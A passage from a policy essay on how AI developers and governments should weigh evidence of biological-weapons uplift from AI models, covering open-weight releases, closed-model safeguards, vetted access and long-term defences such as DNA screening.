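A developer that openly releases a model's weights should rely mainly on a worst-case estimate, because it cannot add safeguards later if new evidence calls for them. The estimate should assume a realistic attacker, since one with unlimited skill and money could make almost any model look dangerous. But it should allow for people who know what to ask, as Brent and McKelvey did, and for tools likely to appear while the model is in use. If the result is close to the developer's threshold, waiting for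 better evidence will usually do less harm than a mistake that lasts for years.

When a company gives the public access to a closed model, it can start with safeguards and use trials with people to decide how broad they should be. It should consider the upper end of a trial's range as well as the central estimate, and relax its safeguards only if it could tolerate an effect as large as the upper end. In Active Site's trial, that was more than a doubling of beginners' success rate. The company still needs a worst-case test to find out what people could do if they got past the safeguards.

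For decisions about **vetted access**, the most useful evidence would come from the missing laboratory trials of trained scientists using a model alongside their normal tools. Tests of public safeguards are a poor substitute. SecureBio's experts found that GPT-5.5 tended to withhold practical details but still offer high-level direction. They thought withholding the details would probably limit how much the model helped novices, but the high-level direction might help experienced people identify obstacles and plan their research.

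Checking someone's qualifications may not reveal everything they could do with AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts may use it to work in neighbouring fields where they lack knowledge. Until better trials exist, companies could begin with a small group of users, record how the models help them, and expand access gradually. That would limit the harm from a mistake and provide some of the missing evidence.

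**Long-term investment.** Governments need to decide on DNA screening, outbreak detection and similar defences years before they know what AI models will be able to do when those defences are in use. The steady rise in SecureBio's index therefore matters more for these decisions than whether one model has crossed a threshold. Turner's criticism matters less here, because officials deciding whether to prepare need to know the direction of change more than the exact danger from a particular score. Peppin and colleagues' advice to study the whole path to an attack can help officials decide which defences to fund. If a screening system takes three years to build, a government that waits for a trial to show a large benefit to attackers will remain exposed for another three years.
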